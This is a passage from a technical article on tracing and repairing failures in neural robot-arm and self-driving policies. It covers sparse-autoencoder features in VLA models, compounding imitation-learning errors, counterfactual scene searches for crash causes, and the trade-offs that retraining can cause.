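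Researchers told a real robot arm to approach red or yellow chips. When they suppressed features in the expert's last layer, the hand ended up further from the chips it was told to approach, but they could not reliably make the arm choose the other colour. They kept the changes small because stronger ones could cause sudden movements that endangered people nearby.

### General and memorised features

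In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot policy's features respond to events that recur across tasks or to particular demonstrations. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many recordings. A memorised feature responds to one recording, scene or narrow version of a task, and usually stays active for much of it.

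The team labelled 30 features by hand and used them to train simple classifiers, one for each of two data sets. These classifiers took into account how many recordings a feature appeared in, how often it switched on, how strong it was and how long it stayed active. They then classified thousands of features:

| Model and training data | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal tasks | 0.4% | 99.6% |
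| π0.5, LIBERO | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 10.8% | 89.2% |

DROID is a larger set of real-robot recordings, with 1,545 tasks compared with 130 in LIBERO. Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied training data produces more general features. That is plausible, but they used a different classifier for each data set. If a feature switches on once in every recording, lasts for a tenth of it and has a peak strength of 1, the LIBERO classifier gives it a 49 per cent chance of being general, while the DROID classifier gives it 83 per cent. Some of the difference in generality between the data sets could therefore come from the classifiers.

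A feature can also look memorised because the thing it detects is rare in the data. If only one recording contains scissors, a feature that would recognise scissors anywhere will activate only in that recording. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the data can cause such mistakes. The share of features that are memorised also doesn't measure how much they control the robot, since a few general features might have most of the influence on its actions.

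Steering gives more direct evidence about individual features. One feature in π0.5 was active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp. Increasing it made the hand move above the object and hover there. Another was active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Increasing that one made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had a predictable effect across three different tasks, not just in one scene. Memorised features had less consistent effects, though increasing them sometimes seemed to make the robot repeat a learned movement.

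Both features came from π0.5's vision-language part, where Jin and colleagues found that setting one feature to zero had little effect. The results are compatible if several features contain similar information, because the policy can then work without one of them, but a large enough increase in one can still redirect the arm. An engineer who tested a feature only by removing it might wrongly conclude that it can't change what the robot does.

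Swann and colleagues also compared versions of π0.5 during training. Knowledge insulation, which keeps robot training from degrading the vision-language part, slightly raised the typical feature's estimated chance of being general, from about 0.18 or 0.19 to 0.21, though they call the evidence weak. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adapted their measures to compare VLAs with robot policies that also predict what will happen next.

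### Does a separate action expert restore an interface?

In a modular robot, one component might pass "soup, 40 centimetres ahead" to another that moves the arm. A VLA with an action expert also has two parts, and experiments suggest their roles differ somewhat. Grant and colleagues found that replacing activations in SmolVLA's expert usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while replacing them in its vision-language part usually made the arm stall. Probes also recovered much more about the robot's physical state from the expert than from the vision-language part.

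The division is only partial. In π0.5, probes identified the goal with up to 76 per cent accuracy in the vision-language part and up to 66 per cent in the expert. The expert also draws on the vision-language part at every layer, rather than receiving a single output from it.

Engineers can still use the boundary to test for one kind of mistake. Suppose a robot is told to pick up the soup but picks up the ketchup. They could add the activations for "soup" to the vision-language part and run the robot again. If it now picks up the soup, the goal probably went wrong before that point. If it still picks up the ketchup, the fault may lie later, or the edit may not have worked. This resembles changing "vehicle" to "pedestrian" in Uber's object list, except that engineers have to calculate the edit for each model and check that it works in that scene.

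They have no comparable way to correct an object's position. If the hand reaches five centimetres to the left of the soup, the vision-language part may have represented the soup in the wrong place, or the expert may have turned the right position into the wrong movement. Grant and colleagues suggest that a confident movement to the wrong place indicates a fault in the expert, while a failure to commit to any movement indicates a fault in the vision-language part. They based that rule on runs in which they had caused the fault themselves. Anyone using it would wrongly blame the expert if the vision-language part had supplied the wrong position.

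Linear probes might fill part of this gap. Swann and colleagues describe earlier work in which probes read object positions and other states from most of OpenVLA's layers with more than 90 per cent accuracy. According to Grant and colleagues, Buurmeijer's team used linear probes to alter π0.5's activations and changed both its grasp and the object it chose. To use a probed position as an interface, engineers would also have to show that changing the encoded position by five centimetres moves the robot's hand five centimetres.

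## Tracing and repairing a failure in a system that keeps acting

Suppose a robot arm nudges a cup aside four seconds into a task, reaches for the cup's old position at seven seconds and closes its gripper on empty air at nine. Closing the gripper would have been correct if the cup had still been there; the mistake was nudging the cup five seconds earlier. Each action a controller takes changes its next input, so engineers must find the moment when a failure began before they can examine or alter the activations behind it.

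### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can affect behaviour cloning. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the policy would cost at most εT more than the expert. But a mistake can affect every later step, so the guarantee is weaker:

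J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost could be as high as 10 instead of 0.1.

A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. If the policy never recovers, a mistake can spoil every step from then on, which is about 50 of the 100 steps on average. The policy makes a mistake in about a tenth of runs, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about 5 per run.

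The bound holds whether or not a mistake can be corrected. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a better bound of J(expert) + uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The added cost is small for a slight drift, which a driver can correct within a second or two, but large for a mistake that puts the car in front of a lorry. Here ε must be the policy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and that rate cannot be measured from a recording of an expert.

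*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the extra cost can grow in proportion to T, rather than quadratically, if training uses a logarithmic loss and the policy applies the same rule at every step. The proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's rule exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions in a given situation vary, the extra cost can still grow quadratically.

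These results suit games with a few possible moves better than steering. If the expert steers by 2.00 degrees and the network by 2.01, that counts as a different action, so ε could be close to 1 even for a network that drives well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some tasks with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a one-centimetre error that grows by 5 per cent per step reaches 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

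Their result holds for smooth, predictable imitating policies, even if the expert is also smooth and predictable and the system naturally damps disturbances. The demonstrations fit two possible systems that need different corrections, and a policy that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them. More varied demonstrations can prevent this. In the team's simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and outputting several actions at a time helped further.

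### Deciding when a failure began

Researchers use different rules to decide when a failure began. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for the first divergence from an ideal path. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of navigation agents, looks for the earliest error that contributed to the failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses the moment when the robot's hand lost the object for the last time or the moment when 90 per cent of successful attempts had got further than the failed attempt ever did, whichever came first.

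These rules give different times for the cup failure. The hand touched the cup at four seconds, and may have left its ideal path before that. If nine in ten successful attempts had grasped the cup by six seconds, the comparison with successful attempts would put the failure at six. The network may have gone wrong at two seconds, when it began a movement that would clip the cup. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) explicitly defines the failure time as the earliest point at which the mistake becomes apparent on video, which can be later than the point at which the network went wrong.

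People can agree fairly well on what visibly failed. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers labelled 30 failed robot runs, and their majority label matched the original one in 27. But a label such as "failed to grasp" shows where in the task the robot failed, not why. *Body and Soul* (2026) goes a little further, estimating from 193 failed runs of one robot policy that 43 per cent of failures involved a wrong decision, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of the order of steps. In another 53 per cent, the physical movement failed.

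### Replaying a crash and changing the scene

Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end neural controller scrapes a barrier at a motorway exit. Engineers would start by running the recorded sensor data through the controller with the same weights and comparing the planned paths with those in the log. If the paths differ, the replay is missing something that affected the original drive.

A replay may lack the network's memory. If a network carries activations from one moment to the next, it can respond to a sign it passed a minute ago. A replay that starts ten seconds before a crash leaves that sign out, so engineers must start the replay earlier or restore the saved activations.

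π0 starts each action from random numbers, so replaying the same images can produce a different movement unless the log includes those numbers. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), 69 of 140 failed robot runs had a successful counterpart with the same task and starting state. The actions in each pair already differed at the first step. A successful replay is therefore weak evidence that a fault is gone. If a failure recurs in 30 per cent of runs, five replays will all succeed 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

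Recorded images do not change when the car's plan changes, so engineers need a simulator to find out whether a change would have prevented the crash. They should run the scene unchanged first. If the simulated car misses the barrier, the simulator may have left out something important, such as glare or a wet road. Even if the simulated car also crashes, the cause may be different, because a network can respond to flaws in the simulated images, as PilotNet did. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) uses only the incident recording instead of a simulator. This gives engineers a ranking of possible causes, but they cannot test them by rerunning the scene.

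Once the crash recurs in simulation, engineers can remove one object at a time. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) does this with every object in scenes from the CARLA simulator and measures how the driving changes. This method fails if either the lorry or the cones alone would have made the car steer into the barrier. Removing one leaves the other to cause the crash, so both appear harmless.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) starts with an empty road and adds one object at a time, which would identify both the lorry and the cones. But this method would miss a crash that requires two objects together, such as a lorry that narrows the lane and a cone in the remaining gap.

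Engineers can look for the critical moment in a similar way. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) restores a robot simulator to the state before a suspect action, tries another action and lets the policy continue. *WhatIf* (2026) estimates how much better the best alternative action would have done in the same physical situation. If no alternative would have done better, the choice of action at that point did not cause the failure.

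If a careful driver can avoid the barrier by taking control three seconds before impact, but not two seconds before, the crash became unavoidable between those times, though the network may have made its mistake much earlier. A change can also prevent a crash without correcting any mistake. For example, briefly slowing a car a kilometre before it would hit a crossing cyclist may save her only because she has left the road by the time it arrives.

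### Searching for causes in combination

Testing every combination of objects soon takes a lot of computation, since 15 objects have 32,768 possible combinations. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) looked for a faster method in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. Actual causality is a theory about the causes of one particular event. It covers cases such as two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, when either match is enough to start the fire. Removing just one match would not have prevented the fire, yet both are causes.

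The team explains a crash by finding a set of obstacles, none of them superfluous, that still produces the crash when all the others are removed. They call this a sufficient explanation. For moving vehicles, they also require that the car's sensors detected every obstacle in the set before the crash, and that the car hits the same obstacle as before.

The search first removes random groups of obstacles and records which removals change the outcome. It then gives each obstacle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that contains it and whose removal changes the outcome. If removing the lorry alone prevents the crash, the lorry scores 1. If removing either a cone or a bollard alone doesn't prevent the crash but removing both does, each scores ½. Next, the search rebuilds the scene, starting with the highest-scoring obstacles, until the crash recurs. An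 optional last step looks for a smaller set of those obstacles that still reproduces the crash.

The researchers tested this on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simulator in which a neural network steers a car around obstacles using lidar. The table gives the median number of simulation runs. The full search used 200 runs to estimate responsibility, and the version without the last step used 100:

| Obstacles on track | Every combination | Guided search with last step | Guided search without last step |
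|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 105 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 105 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 109 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 109 |

With 15 obstacles, the full guided search needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive one, and its explanations were just as small. Skipping the last step reduced the runs to about a tenth, but the typical explanation then contained nine or ten obstacles instead of three. With six obstacles, trying every combination was faster. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* repeats the team's claim of "orders of magnitude" savings, which is more than these results show.

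The obstacles that are enough to reproduce a crash may not be the ones engineers should remove to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so in the paper's terms they form a necessary explanation.

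The follow-up study used 15 to 19 obstacles and added a second driving simulator, MetaDrive. The guided search always needed fewer runs than the exhaustive one. It sometimes needed less than a quarter as many in LiteRacer, but only 5 to 28 per cent fewer in MetaDrive. Under the study's definition, a removal avoids the crash even if the car then hits a different obstacle, so engineers would still have to check that the car gets through safely.

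Both studies assume that the same scene always produces the same drive. If a policy chose its actions partly at random and each combination needed 20 runs, 399 runs would become 7,980. They also assume that removing one obstacle leaves the others where they were, but removing a braking car from real traffic would change what the cars behind it did. Because the method treats the controller as a black box, it identifies objects in the scene but not what the network did with them. If the lorry and cones explain the crash, the method can't show whether, for example, the network misjudged their distance or mistook the gap between them for a lane.

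### Attributing failures in current driving networks and VLAs

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether six driving policies respond to a pedestrian close to the car's route. They erased the pedestrian from real images and compared the paths planned with and without the pedestrian. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. They also made a simulated night-time version of each image, a change that should not affect the correct path.

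The researchers used 246 scenes from Singapore, each at its recorded speed and at supplied speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 combinations of scene, policy and speed, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian later walked, so showing the pedestrian to the policy should have changed the path. They counted a response as avoidance if the path moved by at least half a metre on average and the clearance grew by at least as much. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9 per cent) qualified. For every policy, the night edit moved the path further on average than removing the pedestrian did.

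This is strong evidence that the pedestrian had little effect on these short plans, but it does not mean the cars would have hit 98 per cent of the pedestrians. The test was open-loop and covered only 2.5 seconds, so a car might have braked later. The recorded car was stationary in most scenes, so a supplied speed of 8 metres per second could conflict with a policy's other inputs. At the recorded speeds alone, 53 cases called for a response and one qualified as avoidance.

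In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a robot arm's risk of failure would fall if engineers removed one visual problem, such as fog or poor lighting. If the risk is 0.8 with fog and blur and 0.3 with blur alone, removing the fog lowers it by 0.5. They trained a predictor on 2,500 simulated runs of each policy. When several problems occurred together, its estimates were off by an average of 0.10 for OpenVLA and 0.06 for π0.5. The best of three general-purpose vision-language models was off by 0.24 and 0.25, respectively.

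In a trial on a real robot, the predictor gave darkness a high score and a distracting object a low one. After the researchers corrected the lighting, the arm completed its task with no change to the policy.

The method covers only the kinds of problem in its training data, and it predicts the policy's failures without explaining them. The main version uses general image features rather than the policy's activations, and a version that used the activations was slightly less accurate. When none of the known problems was present, it predicted OpenVLA's failures little better than chance for much of the run. Problems can also combine, as the lorry and cones did. For some pairs, the predictor estimated that removing both problems would help OpenVLA much more than the sum of the benefits from removing each one alone.

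*CorrectAD* (2025) relies more on judgement. It gives a model a video of a collision, along with the planned path, and asks whether the cause was in the foreground, the background or the weather. The model might attribute a crash to rain even if the crash would also have happened in sunshine. Engineers can check by removing the rain and running the planner again.

Grant and colleagues suggest a simple test of how widespread a robot's fault is. If a policy fails on several neighbouring starting layouts but succeeds on the layouts on either side, the fault probably concerns one arrangement of objects, not the whole model. The test helps engineers decide what training data to collect, but it doesn't show why the arrangement is difficult.

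### Why a repair can break something else

In a modular pipeline, engineers can replace one part, check its output and rerun the parts that depend on it, much as Uber did with the Tempe recording. Fixing one part can still cause errors in another. If a planner has learned to compensate for a detector that overestimates distances by 10 per cent, correcting the detector will make the planner brake too early. But engineers can compare the detector's old and new distances to see what changed.

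In a jointly trained network, the same weights contribute to many decisions. Suppose braking equals w₁ × "dark shape" + w₂ × "upright shape", where 1 is full braking, and training has produced w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.2. The car brakes fully for a pedestrian in a dark coat, but it also brakes at 0.8 for the shadow of a bridge. Engineers then retrain the network only on images of shadows:

| Weights | Braking for shadow | Braking for pedestrian in dark coat |
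|---|---|---|
| Original (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Retrained on shadows only (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Retrained on both (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 |

The shadow images contain no upright shape, so training on them changes only w₁. This stops the false braking, but the car then barely brakes for the pedestrian. Training on images of both shadows and pedestrians avoids the problem, as long as some of the pedestrians wear dark coats. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of dependence entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

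After retraining, several driving networks improved on one measure but got worse on another. PilotNet became less stable on the road, Li and colleagues' planner strayed further from the human driver's path, and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's network had more stop-sign violations on one set of routes. None of these teams was trying to fix the cause of a particular crash, so the results show that such trade-offs happen but not how often repairs cause them.

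### Repair by data and testing

Engineers can often correct a policy without knowing what went wrong inside it. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), Ross and colleagues let the policy act and ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reaches. They add these answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on the combined set and repeat. If a car drifts towards the kerb, the expert's answers provide examples of how to steer back, whatever caused the drift. Keeping the earlier data also reduces the risk that new examples will undo an old skill, as they did in the shadow repair.

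With enough rounds, DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most roughly uεT, instead of εT². ε is the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen kind could achieve over the situations from all the rounds. If the network cannot fit the old and new examples together, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak. The experiments used a racing game and Super Mario Bros. On a real road, someone would have to supervise an imperfect policy while it made mistakes.

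*Compounding Physical RSI* (2026) uses a similar cycle for robot arms. It runs the current policy in a simulator, finds the stage where each attempt failed, selects corrective examples for that stage, retrains the policy and checks the result before starting again. Two policies with the same success rate may fail at different stages and so need different examples. Engineers need to know only the stage to choose these examples, so they can do it without identifying the activations responsible for the failure.

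The argument for relying on large-scale testing is that it directly measures how often the system fails, which is what passengers care about. If a car completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such runs is below one in 1,000. They can calculate this without understanding the network.

The calculation applies only to runs like those in the test. In Yang and colleagues' study, a policy's rank on two standard benchmarks poorly predicted how it behaved near pedestrians at a new site. One policy, DiffusionDrive, planned to cover only half the distance that human drivers covered. A policy can avoid many collisions by covering less distance, without responding to pedestrians, and a collision count would not distinguish it from one that detects them and gives way.

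Averages can also hide new faults. Suppose the old version of a network fails in 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails in 60. The new version may have corrected 80 failures and introduced 40 new ones, some involving children or cyclists. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions scene by scene, and run each scene several times if the policy samples its actions at random.

A causal search of the scene can make such testing more useful, even though it does not explain the network. If the lorry and cones are enough to reproduce the motorway crash, engineers can keep them in place and vary the rest of the scene to produce hundreds of related cases. They can train the network on some of these cases and test it on the others, as well as on ordinary exits where the old version drove well. They must repeat the tests if they retrain the network, because the earlier results apply only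 to the earlier weights.
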